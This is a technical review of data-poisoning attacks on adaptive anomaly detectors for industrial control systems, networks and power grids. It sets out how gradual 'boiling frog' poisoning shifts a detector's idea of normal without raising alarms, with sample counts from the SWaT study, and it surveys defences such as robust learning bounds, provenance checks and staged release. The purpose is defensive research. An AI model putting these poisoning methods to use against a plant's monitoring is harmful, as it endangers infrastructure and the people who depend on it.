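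*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes attacks that let something harmful through from attacks that cause so many errors that people stop using the system. The paper demonstrates the second kind on a spam filter, which learned from the attacker's messages to block legitimate mail. In a control room, the equivalent would be a detector that raises so many false alarms that staff ignore it.

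Attackers differ in how much of the data they control. A spammer can write whole messages but can't change anyone else's. Someone who sends extra traffic through a computer network can raise every measurement of traffic volume, up to the links' capacity, but can't lower any. An intruder who has taken over a sensor can set its readings to any value, but the other sensors still measure the real process.

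Attackers need to know something about the learning method, the measurements it uses and the data it trains on. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that attackers know the method, because a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. They add that assuming attackers know everything can exaggerate the threat.

Finally, the attacker has to hide the attack. False records that trigger an alarm may never reach the training data. The updated model must also keep handling ordinary data correctly, since a burst of false alarms would prompt an investigation.

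### Why retraining opens the door

An adaptive detector checks each reading against its current definition of normal, then uses the readings that pass to update that definition. Suppose a detector tracks the pressure in a pipe with a running average whose forgetting factor is 0.999, and raises an alarm when a reading is more than 1 bar from the average. The pressure is normally 5 bar, so a reading of 8 bar raises an alarm. A reading that raises no alarm can move the average by at most 0.001 bar. But 2,000 such readings could move it to 7 bar, and the detector would then accept 8 bar as normal without having raised an alarm at any point.

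*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) shows that if a detector of this type forgets old data, the number of false readings an attacker needs grows in proportion to the distance the average must move. If the detector keeps all data, the number grows exponentially, because each new reading counts for less than the one before. A plain average that starts with 1,000 genuine readings would need about 6,400 false ones to move by 2 bar. Moving it by 5 bar would take about 147,000, compared with 5,000 for the running average. However, the plain average also adapts very slowly to genuine changes.

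These figures assume that the attacker supplies every reading. Genuine readings of 5 bar would pull the average back. If a share ν of the readings is false, the average can settle at most ν/(1 − ν) bar above normal, which is 0.11 bar when 10% are false. Kloft and Laskov prove strict limits of this kind, and their tests on real web traffic closely matched the theory.

Retraining only on readings without alarms can remove this protection. Once the average passes 6 bar, genuine readings raise alarms and drop out of the training data, so they no longer pull the average back. An attacker who supplies slightly more than half the readings could push the average past that point. The detector would then be flagging ordinary pressure, so Kloft and Laskov also calculate how much an attacker can achieve without pushing false alarms above a given rate.

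Limiting the share of retraining data that an attacker can corrupt helps little once an intruder controls all of a sensor's readings. Only a conflict with other measurements can then reveal the shift in those readings.

### An early result from network monitoring

Some of the first measurements of gradual poisoning came from computer networks. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for unusual traffic on a backbone network. PCA finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and the detector raised an alarm when traffic didn't fit them. If an attacker makes the traffic on one route vary more, PCA includes that variation in its normal patterns, so a later flood of traffic on the same route, intended to overload a target, looks less unusual.

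The researchers used measurements from Abilene, a network with 12 connection points and 54 monitored links. Their preliminary report, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), found that adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links raised the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. The 2011 account by Huang and colleagues reports an increase from 3.67% to 28%.

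They also tested a slower attack on a detector that was retrained every week. Before each retraining, they removed all the traffic that the previous version had flagged. Even so, an attacker who increased the added traffic by 5% a week had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks. They called this "boiling frog" poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. Replacing PCA with a variant of PCA that limits the influence of outliers substantially reduced the attack's effect.

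The attacker needed only to be able to send traffic and to know something about the existing volume. A physical plant is a harder target because false readings also affect the equipment.

### The SWaT study

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) tested gradual poisoning on an autoencoder that monitors a physical process. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The researchers scaled the data so that normal values ran from −0.5 to 0.5. The detector raised an alarm when the largest reconstruction error among the signals stayed above a threshold, usually 0.2, for a whole detection window.

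The data came from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, which recorded 51 signals every second during seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 staged attacks. The researchers chose seven attacks in which a single false tank-level reading leads the controller to overfill or drain a tank. Because they had no access to the plant and the attack recordings contained only the false readings, not the true ones, they simulated these attacks by altering recordings of normal operation. Each test modelled only three or four of the signals.

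In the simulations, the attacker controlled one sensor, and its false readings went to both the controller and the detector. The attacker also knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule, and wanted the retrained detector to accept the planned false level. Retraining used only data that raised no alarm, so the falsified training data had to stay below the alarm threshold. The retrained detector also had to raise no false alarms on normal data.

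The researchers compared a simple method of generating the false data with one based on optimization. The table shows how many poisoned samples the simple method needed when the detector processed sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings. Each sample is a series of readings covering at least one full cycle of the process.

| False level reading | Intended effect | Alarm threshold | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
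|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 101, slow rise | Tank drains | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Sensor 301, slow fall | Tank overflows | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Sensor 401, sudden fall | Tank overflows | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| Sensor 301, sudden rise (attack 7) | Tank drains | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Sensor 301, sudden rise (attack 32) | Tank drains | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Sensor 101, sudden rise | Tank drains | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
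| Sensor 101, sudden fall | Tank overflows | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

The simple method succeeded in 25 of the 28 cases, and the optimization method succeeded in 20. Within 300 rounds of calculation, the optimization method found no solution at any sequence length for sensor 401, at the three longer lengths for the slow fall on sensor 301, or at the longest length for the sudden rise on sensor 101. An attacker who allowed more rounds or used a better method might still succeed in these cases.

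An attack that needs only a few poisoned samples can still take a long time. The researchers retrained the detector after each new sample. If a plant retrained weekly on one new sample each time, an attack that needed 39 samples would take nine months. During that time, the process might change enough to undo the poisoning, or staff might notice the false readings. In tests on artificial wave-shaped signals, many attacks needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data.

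The attack also worked less well when the planned false reading lay outside the signal's normal range. With the artificial signals, poisoning could get false readings accepted up to 0.9 units from the true value if they stayed inside the range, and up to 0.5 units if they fell outside it. This limit came partly from the network's design, which kept its output between −1 and 1.

*Can't Boil This Frog*, a 2020 preprint, concluded that neural-network detectors for physical systems were harder to poison than models for malware or images. The later SWaT results don't rule that out, but they show that poisoning a detector can still take only one or two samples.

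### Lower thresholds and longer sequences

Lowering the alarm threshold makes it harder to inject false data without raising an alarm. At a threshold of 0.2, the two slow attacks, a rise on sensor 101 and a fall on sensor 301, succeeded with one or two samples at every sequence length. At 0.1, the slow rise needed up to eight samples, and the slow fall succeeded only at the shortest length.

A lower threshold risks more false alarms, though Kravchik and colleagues found that they could lower it to 0.05 without causing any in the SWaT data. This may not hold in a working plant, whose normal behaviour changes more over the years than SWaT's did in eleven days of recording. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a change in SWaT's normal behaviour caused frequent false alarms in most of the detectors.

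Longer sequences make poisoning harder because the same false reading appears in many overlapping sequences and has to look normal in all of them. They also made the detector slightly less accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with sequences of 30. The F1 score doesn't show whether the loss came from false alarms or missed attacks.

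Running two detectors at once also helped. On an artificial signal, an attacker needed eight samples to poison a detector that used sequences of two readings, and five to poison one that used sequences of 22. When either could raise the alarm, the attacker needed 62. For a slightly smaller false reading, the figures were five, three and 12, so the benefit depends heavily on what the attacker is trying to hide.

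### Some detectors are more fragile than others

The choice of detector also matters. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* describes tests of 11 detectors on SWaT data. The researchers added recorded attack readings to the normal training data, equal to 1% to 10% of its size. This could happen in practice if someone sabotaged the historian or forgot to label an attack.

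| Detector | F1 with clean data | F1 with 1% attack readings |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with memory of past readings | 0.881 | 0.440 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.398 |
| Angle-based | 0.874 | 0.305 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.335 |

The last three detectors compare a new reading with the training readings closest to it, so a few attack readings in the training data can make a similar attack look normal. Detectors that summarize all the data were much more stable. PCA had an F1 score of 0.813 with clean data, and its score never fell by more than 0.045. The score of an isolation forest, which uses many random decision trees, didn't fall at all, but it was only 0.733 with clean data.

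The sharpest falls may be exaggerated. For most detectors, the researchers split the readings at random, so some attack readings in the training data may have come from within seconds of those in the test data. A detector based on nearest neighbours would be especially sensitive to this. PCA's good result also needs caution, because the contamination was not designed to defeat it. The network attack, which did target PCA, made it miss several times as many attacks.

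### Power grids and automatic controllers

*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research for power grids. In one study, researchers altered records of past demand and temperature and found that load forecasts were vulnerable even with attack detectors in place. An inflated forecast can make an operator start unneeded generators, while a low one can leave the grid short of power. In other studies, researchers poisoned software that detects electricity theft, screens grid measurements for bad data or classifies disturbances. In another, poisoning a program that sets electricity prices stopped it from learning properly, made it lose money or increased peak demand.

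Bad-data screening offers only partial protection, since errors that fit the grid's equations leave the residuals unchanged.

Agah and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected poisoning in favour of evasion because they assume that training is secure. Their review covers eight poisoning studies and nine on evasion, so its selection doesn't show how large the gap is. It also reports no error rates or attack sizes that would allow a comparison with SWaT. The review is good evidence that many types of grid model can be poisoned in experiments, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could poison one in a working grid.

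Poisoning can also affect the controller itself. Engineers increasingly design controllers directly from recorded data when they don't know the equations that describe a plant. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) examines attacks that make the resulting controller perform worse while the data still pass an anomaly check. The check uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings is from the average, allowing for how the readings normally vary together. This distance doesn't indicate the direction of the difference, so very different sets of readings can have the same score.

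### Attacks on later learning

Most poisoning makes a model wrong about something it is learning now or has already learned. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) tested attacks that make it harder for a model to learn something new, sometimes in a later round of training. In infrastructure, such an attack could target a maintenance model that is due to be trained next year to recognize a new type of pump failure.

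This would be hard to catch by testing the model right after the poisoned update, because the model might still recognize every known failure and there would be no examples yet of the new one.

Researchers ran 4,480 simulations with two sets of small images, using three methods designed to let a model learn new classes without forgetting old ones. In the crudest attack, they gave all the images in one round the label of a class that the model would learn later. This reduced accuracy on the later class by up to 62% for handwritten digits and up to 40% for colour photographs.

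The subtler attacks made small changes to fewer than half of the images in a round. When the researchers altered images of the class the model was learning, accuracy on that class usually fell to almost zero. When they altered only images from the previous round, the results were mixed. One variant made no difference to one learning method and improved another's accuracy in five of eight cases. A second variant reduced accuracy by up to 10% in some cases and improved it in others.

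The evidence that an attacker can secretly block later learning is therefore weak. The attack that reliably blocked learning needed control of every label in a round, and a simple inspection of the images would have revealed it. The study also used no sensor data, and each round introduced a single class, whereas a plant's detector usually keeps learning about the same few kinds of event. A model rebuilt from clean records would not inherit the problem.

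### How realistic the attacks are

One objection is that the simulated attackers know too much, since no real attacker knows next month's demand or pressure readings. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, assumed an attacker who knew the whole stream of training data in advance, including its order, and could alter a limited number of records.

In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) proved that an attacker who sees only past data can do almost as well as one who also sees future data, and that the gap shrinks as more data arrives. But their attacker could still observe the model and alter each record before the model learned from it. The proof also assumes that the genuine data don't drift, although drift is the usual reason for retraining a model.

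Kravchik and colleagues defend their assumption that the attacker has full knowledge by arguing that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial systems. They also argue that an attacker who didn't know the retraining schedule could still succeed, but would have to repeat the attack. State sponsorship makes detailed knowledge plausible for a few well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't show that they would choose poisoning over a quicker form of sabotage. The best reason to choose poisoning is that an attacker who controls only a few sensors may find it very hard to do serious physical damage while evading a good detector.

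Operators install redundant sensors to protect against independent faults. They are less effective against deliberate poisoning, because the same intruder may be able to compromise sensors that are in the same place and often from the same supplier.

A more serious objection is that the SWaT study used recorded data, which can't respond to an attack. In a real plant, if a false reading shows that a tank is low, the controller pumps in more water. The flow meter registers the extra water, and the tank's true level rises. The attacker then has to keep the false reading consistent with a process that the attack is changing.

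Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* by adding a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, whose controllers react to falsified readings. They expected this reaction to make the poisoning easier to detect and less effective, and they report that the simulation showed how hard it is to poison a system under active control. An attacker would therefore probably need more poisoned samples in a working plant than in the tests on the SWaT recordings.

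### Real cases

All of these experiments used recordings, testbeds or simulations, and none of the studies describes a poisoning attack on infrastructure in service. They examine what an attacker could do without surveying incident reports, so they don't show whether anyone has publicly documented a real case. Attackers can easily send data to a spam filter, yet Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the known real attacks on spam filters were mostly evasion.

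A shortage of known cases would be only weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen. Successful poisoning raises no alarm, and its traces can look like drift or a badly calibrated sensor. Investigators would need the original readings, the data used for each update and the earlier versions of the model to tell poisoning from these other causes. An operator that overwrites these records at every retraining may never learn why its detector missed an attack.

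## Learning rules with proven limits on corrupted data

A proof of robustness can cover every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold in the plant. This matters because an attacker may try something different from the attacks a model has survived in experiments.

### Staying close to the previous model

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse a model that learns from one batch of records after another, for example a week's data at a time. Each update chooses the parameters w that minimise

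average error on the new batch + ½H(w − previous w)²

The second term penalises distance from the previous model, and the designer sets its strength H. With many parameters, H is a matrix, so the penalty can be stronger for some parameters than others. For a model that estimates a single quantity, such as a town's usual evening water demand, and measures error as half the squared difference, the rule is a running average with a forgetting factor of H/(1 + H). If H is 9, the factor is 0.9.

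Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties:

- An attack is frequent if the attacker falsifies a fixed share of the batches however long the model runs, and rare if the total number of false batches stays fixed.
- It is unbounded if the mean square of the falsification grows at least as fast as the number of batches, and bounded otherwise. Any falsification of constant size therefore counts as bounded, even one that doubles a reading.
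- It is shifting if it moves the average of the records, and non-shifting if it only adds noise around the correct average.

The table shows when a learner of this type can still be sure of converging on the correct parameters.

| Frequency | Size | Effect on the records | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifts the average | None possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | None possible |
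| Rare | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with a check across consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Adds noise only | Yes, and a tailored penalty speeds it up |

### Sustained shifts

The proof for frequent, shifting attacks needs only the running average. Suppose true demand is 400 cubic metres and an attacker adds 20 to every batch. If the model gradually forgets its past, it converges on 420. If it doesn't forget, it never corrects the error in its starting value, so it would be wrong even with honest data. Changing H from batch to batch doesn't help, because the altered records, like those from a meter that reads too high, look the same as records of a real rise in demand.

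Noise prevents the learner from reaching an accurate estimate only if the noise keeps growing. Averaging T batches divides the variance of the noise by at most T. If an attacker adds noise with a variance of 10,000 to each of 10,000 batches, the final estimate still has a variance of at least 1. A longer run would not reduce this minimum if the variance of the noise grew in proportion to the number of batches.

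van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, give an example in which even a few false records leave a permanent error. Suppose 80% of records show the usual value, 10% are higher and 10% are lower by the same amount. The high records may be false, or the low ones, and the data fit both explanations equally well. Whatever the model learns, it will be wrong under one of them, and more data of the same kind won't reduce the error.

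These results apply to learners that have only the records. A second meter or an inspection adds information that the proofs don't cover. Without such information, a plant is poorly protected, because an intruder who controls a sensor can falsify every batch in the same direction.

### A check across consecutive updates

If only a few batches are false, the operator can discard them, but first has to recognise them. A large change in the parameters may come from either a false batch or an honest batch correcting a model that earlier attacks had corrupted.

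Hu and Duan resolve this by combining the last two changes so that the effect of everything before them cancels out. For the running average with a forgetting factor of 0.9, their score is the size of

(latest change − 0.9 × previous change) / 0.1

| Situation | Starting estimate | Two batches | Two changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted model, honest batches | 420 | 400, 400 | −2, −1.8 | 0 |
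| Correct model, second batch false | 400 | 400, 380 | 0, −2 | 20 |

In this simple case the score equals the difference between the two batches. The operator could calculate that difference directly from the data, but the method also works when the older batch is gone, because it needs only the last few models and some information about how each batch constrained them. A high score doesn't show which batch was false, so the system discards both updates and returns to the model before them.

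If K of T batches are false, the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T. If the number of false batches doubles, the total number of batches must quadruple to keep the same limit on error.

Hu and Duan tested the check on two sets of photographs, each split into 100 batches of 500 images, and falsified 10 of the batches. The check flagged every false batch in both sets. On the set with 100 classes, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without an attack, while two existing methods, one using an ordinary distance penalty and the other replaying stored examples, learned more slowly. The accuracy curves of these two methods showed little sign of an attack, so an operator monitoring only accuracy could have missed it.

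However, the attack on that set was crude. It added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described an image. It also falsified the inputs, whereas the proof covers only falsified outcomes in a linear model. The researchers used a rule of thumb, flagging scores far above the recent average, instead of the threshold from the proof.

The assumption that false batches are rare is the one most likely to fail in a plant. An attacker who raises the readings slightly each week produces a low score every time, as in the "boiling frog" attack on network traffic. A sudden attack that continues produces a high score only at the start, because after the system discards the first false batch, the next two match each other and pass. A real and lasting change in demand would pass in the same way, as an operator would want, but it would also violate the proof's assumption that the correct parameters never change.

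If nearly every batch contains false noise, discarding batches would leave almost nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty for each direction in which the parameters can move, to limit the worst effect the noise can have. Under an ordinary penalty, that effect may be concentrated in a parameter that the data contain little information about, such as the temperature coefficient in a month when every evening is at 20 °C. In their test, the adjusted penalty reduced the loss of accuracy. But the guarantee requires the noise to average zero, so it does not cover an attacker who has to push the readings in one direction to make a detector accept a false tank level, as in the SWaT study.

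### Certificates against an attacker who reacts

A certificate is a calculated limit on the damage that any permitted attack can do to a particular learner. Earlier certificates covered attackers who falsify the data before training begins. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives certificates for an attacker who sees the model after every update and chooses the next false record accordingly.

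They assume that each record has the same probability of being false and that false values stay within a permitted range, perhaps because an earlier check removes anything outside it. For parameters θ and any function V, the attacker's long-run average gain cannot exceed the largest possible value of

loss(θ) + expected V(next θ) − V(θ)

The maximum is over all parameters and all permitted false records. The "next θ" of one update is the θ of the following one, so over a long run the V terms cancel and only the average loss remains. The stability proof for a rising control gain also used a function V from step to step. Here every V gives a valid limit, and a computer searches for a V that makes the limit as low as possible.

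If 5% of records are false and each can be wrong by up to 50 units, an attacker can shift a running average by at most 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 units, on average in the long run. Watching the model doesn't raise this limit.

Bose and colleagues use certificates to choose a learning rate and weight decay strength, balancing accuracy on clean data against the limit on damage. In tests on three image datasets with 1% to 5% of records falsified, none of their simulated attacks exceeded the certified limit. Their calculations cover only estimating averages and linear classifiers, not autoencoders like the one in the SWaT study.

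Independence between records is the assumption most likely to fail. An intruder who controls a sensor falsifies a long run of readings, and 5% of a year's records could be every reading for 18 days. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, 100 consecutive records that are wrong by 50 units move the running average by about 32 units, compared with an average of 2.5 if 5% of records were wrong independently. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) similarly criticises standard defences, most of which assume that only a small fraction of the training data is false. A model that learns in stages may receive a stage in which all of the data are false.

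### Extra loss that grows with the corruption

Some guarantees assume a limit only on the number of false records, so the attacker can choose when they occur. These guarantees bound regret, the model's total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters chosen with hindsight. Van Erven and colleagues count only the loss on honest records.

Their method looks at the gradient of each record, which determines how far the record would move the parameters. It keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradients so far, where k is the greatest number of false records the operator expects. At least one gradient on the list must be honest, so the smallest one cannot exceed the largest honest gradient. The method skips any record whose gradient is more than twice that smallest value. Combined with ordinary gradient descent, this keeps the regret below

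2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2)

T is the number of records, D is the width of the parameters' allowed range, and G is the largest gradient from an uncorrupted record. Suppose a model forecasts the flow in a pipe every minute, and its only parameter is the predicted flow, which must stay within a range 100 litres per second wide. If the loss is the absolute error, then D = 100 and G = 1.

| Readings | False readings | Limit on average extra error per honest reading |
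|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a week) | 0 | 2.0 litres per second |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 47 |
| 1,000,000 (almost two years) | 100 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4.3 |

A hundred false readings hardly affect the limit after two years, but if 1% of readings are false throughout, it falls only from 6.3 to 4.3 and never goes below about 4. These limits describe the worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller. Van Erven and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any learner to lose at least DGk/4, so better methods can reduce the multiplier, but the worst-case loss will still grow in proportion to k.

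Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, show that a learner confined to a range of width D loses at most an extra kGD from k false gradients, even if it ignores the corruption, provided each differs from the true gradient by no more than G. Without a limited range, the damage can be much larger. In their simulation of an unconfined learner, reversing 20 of 400 gradients sent the parameters exponentially far from their target. They restore a guarantee by capping the size of each gradient and penalizing large parameters. Up to about √T false gradients then add almost nothing to the loss, but the designer has to know k, and the guarantee is weaker if G is unknown.

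Nobody in a plant knows k, and if the operator sets it too low, the guarantee no longer applies. If the operator sets it too high, the limit is too loose to be useful. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that a seller learning what prices to set must accept a weaker high-probability guarantee when the total corruption is unknown. For a different problem, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) obtains a limit that grows in proportion to the corruption, but only if the learner has an upper bound on the corruption. Achieving the same without that bound remains an open problem.

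Some methods work without a budget. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, analyses a rule that combines several forecasts and gives more weight to those with smaller past errors. If the attacker changes the real losses, the regret due to corruption grows only with the square root of the total corruption, so four times as much corruption doubles it, but if only the records are false, this regret can grow in direct proportion to the corruption. A falsified flow meter doesn't change how much water a town uses, so a utility should rely on the proportional limit. For random data, the result assumes that one forecast is better than the others by a fixed average margin, but in the French lockdown the relative accuracy of the forecasts changed within weeks.

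Low regret doesn't guarantee an accurate model either. After a change in demand, even the best fixed parameters may forecast badly.

### Drift detectors under attack

If an operator retrains a model only after a drift alarm, attackers can target the alarm. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, warn that false records can trigger retraining when nothing has changed, or slow the model's response to a real change. They argue that existing detectors cannot distinguish real drift from an attacker's imitation. Unlike isolated false records, which may look like noise, a consistent group can look like a new operating condition.

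Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that, like an autoencoder, reconstructs its input. A rise in its reconstruction error suggests drift. The detector trains on small batches with an update rule designed to resist outliers, so that a few false records don't distort what it learns. Korycki and Krawczyk report that it was highly robust in experiments on benchmark data streams, but these experiments don't prove that it can recognise every imitation of drift. It is most likely to fail when false records are numerous and consistent, as they would be if an intruder took over a group of sensors.

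Drift alarms are also unreliable evidence of an attack. In tests on data from networks of connected devices, *Online AutoML* (2026) found no clear overlap between the alarms of a standard drift detector and the records whose labels the researchers had reversed. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against their accompanying drift detectors. A utility should therefore test its drift detector and its predictive model together.

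### A joint defence for distributed energy resources

Rooftop solar panels and household batteries can make the voltage on a local grid fluctuate, so some grid operators use a central system to tell each device how much power to supply. An intruder could send false commands. *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Abdeen, Roy and colleagues, 2024) tests a detector for such commands on a simulated version of a standard 13-node test grid. The detector runs beside each device and uses linear regression to predict the command from the local demand and the device's maximum output. It raises an alarm if the command differs from the prediction by more than a threshold.

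The researchers assumed that an attacker had also falsified some of the training data. They trained the regression on 1,000 unlabelled records, of which 10% or 30% were false, using the Huber loss to limit the influence of large errors. They then used 200 trusted records, labelled as normal or as attacks, to choose the Huber limit and the alarm threshold together, so that the detector would separate attacks from normal commands as well as possible. They compared this method with ordinary regression, whose threshold they adjusted on the same trusted records.

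The table shows the results when 30% of the training records were false and the attacker had changed each of them by 100%.

| Change to the command in service | Attacks caught, joint defence | Attacks caught, ordinary regression | Alarms correct, joint defence | Alarms correct, ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 63.2% | 47.3% | 91.3% | 44.5% |
| 70% | 83.2% | 59.0% | 96.2% | 65.3% |
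| 100% | 81.6% | 69.4% | 95.9% | 75.3% |

The main benefit was fewer false alarms. With ordinary regression, more than half of the alarms for the smallest attacks were false. The joint defence still missed over a third of those attacks. When only 10% of the training records were false, the share of attacks caught rose by at most about 7 percentage points, and it did not change for the middle size of attack.

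Abdeen and colleagues did not prove a limit on the damage. Their simulated attacker changed the false training records by at least 40%, but a patient attacker would make smaller changes that stayed below the Huber threshold. They chose a linear model because the devices have little computing power, but it may fit poorly when commands depend on conditions elsewhere in the grid.

The trusted records are the hardest requirement to meet. Forty of the 200 were attacks, and few utilities have that many confirmed attacks on their own equipment. They could simulate some, but the threshold would then suit only the attacks their engineers had imagined. An intruder who reached the trusted records could do more damage with fewer changes, because those records determine how the detector treats the other 1,000.

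## Testing an update before it takes effect

A learning rule's guarantee holds only if the plant meets the rule's assumptions. An operator can add protection by keeping the current version in service and testing each update before deciding whether to adopt it.

Suppose a water utility has a detector that raises an alarm when pressure readings suggest a burst pipe. Version 12 is running in all ten districts, and engineers want to replace it with version 13, which will learn from more recent readings. They record where those readings came from, hold them for a waiting period and then retrain. Next they compare the two versions on a reference set, a protected collection of trusted test cases that no version ever trains on. If version 13 does well, they run it without letting it raise alarms, then release it in one district. They then either extend the release or go back to version 12.

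*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for controllers that learn by trial and error, and advises against full release until engineers have also tested the monitoring and rollback. For OT, CISA advises operators to test first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production.

### Recording where the data came from

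Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. The US National Security Agency gave guidance on provenance in *AI Data Security* (May 2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

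The guidance recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters even one digit of a file. The original data should also carry a digital signature, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. A ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones keeps the history. Before each training run, engineers check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they abort the run and audit the data. The guidance calls for verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, which for an adaptive model means before every update. It also applies the same security standard to that feedback as to the original training data.

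These checks would reveal whether an intruder had rewritten last month's pressure readings in the historian. With source tags, they also help keep a model's own estimates from being fed back to it as measurements. But a signature shows only that a reading has not changed since it was signed, so every reading from the stuck level gauge at Buncefield would have passed.

NSA also suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. The speed of a change is a poor basis for deciding which records to admit. French electricity demand fell abruptly in March 2020 because of a lockdown, while the "boiling frog" attackers increased their added traffic by only 5% a week.

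### Holding new data back

A waiting period, or quarantine, gives staff time to discover a fault before the model learns from it. If they have a 20% chance each week of noticing that a pressure sensor is faulty, a four-week wait lets them catch 59% of new faults before the first bad readings reach training. An eight-week wait raises this to 83%, but it delays learning about every real change by another four weeks.

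The NSA guidance applies this idea to public data collections such as Wikipedia. It advises their maintainers to freeze edits long enough for a review before releasing a copy, so that an attacker has to keep control of the data for longer. A utility could hold its readings in a staging buffer between the plant and the business network, which CISA says operators should audit. The delay does little against an intruder who can control a sensor unnoticed for months.

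Software can screen the data during the wait. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a release process whose first stage looked for missing values, frozen readings and unusual averages or scatter, and kept suspect records out of the drift detector. This screening caught 99.9% of the records in which the researchers had replaced the values at random, but only 0.5% when they changed the units of some values and deleted others. They designed this subtler corruption to evade the filter, to test whether later stages would stop it.

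### What 300 test faults can show

The utility's reference set contains recordings of 300 independent bursts, and version 13 detects them all. A detector that misses 1% of bursts would detect all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, version 13 could therefore miss up to about one burst in 100.

| Independent test faults, none missed | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
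|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the utility has 60 bursts a year, collecting 3,000 would take 50 years. The limit is also much weaker for particular kinds of fault. If only 30 of the 300 bursts began as slow leaks, version 13 could miss up to 9.5% of them. If the 300 recordings came from 10 bursts, each measured by 30 sensors, the limit could be close to 26%, because a detector that misses a burst at one sensor is likely to miss it at others.

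A reference set can reveal damage from any kind of bad feedback if the damage affects cases in the set. If a year of wrong labels has made version 13 worse at spotting bursts, its score on the set will probably fall. But a poisoned detector may behave normally except when it receives one particular false reading. The poisoned detectors in the SWaT study raised no false alarms on normal data, so only a test case resembling the planned attack would have exposed them.

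A higher score doesn't guarantee better results either. *Just Trial Once* (2025) gives a simulated example in which the model that predicts best does not lead to the best outcomes. Version 13 could score higher by finding more minor leaks while missing leaks in a few large mains.

### Small losses that add up

Two equally good versions rarely get identical scores, so a release test usually tolerates a small loss. If each version may detect half a percentage point fewer bursts than its predecessor, 20 updates can reduce the detection rate from 95% to 85% without failing a test. In a test on 300 bursts, a half-point loss is 1.5 bursts, too few to distinguish from chance, but a ten-point loss is 30 bursts, which engineers would easily notice if they also compared every candidate with the same original version.

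*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep. A developer repeatedly proposed changes to a diagnostic model. A new version could be approved only if it was better than its comparison model on sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) or specificity, and no more than five points worse on the other. In the first simulation, the proposals gradually got worse. In the second, they improved for a while, then alternately declined and improved. The table shows the sensitivity of the final approved model.

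| Comparison model | Proposals get worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Last approved version only | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Original only | 0.779 | 0.749 |
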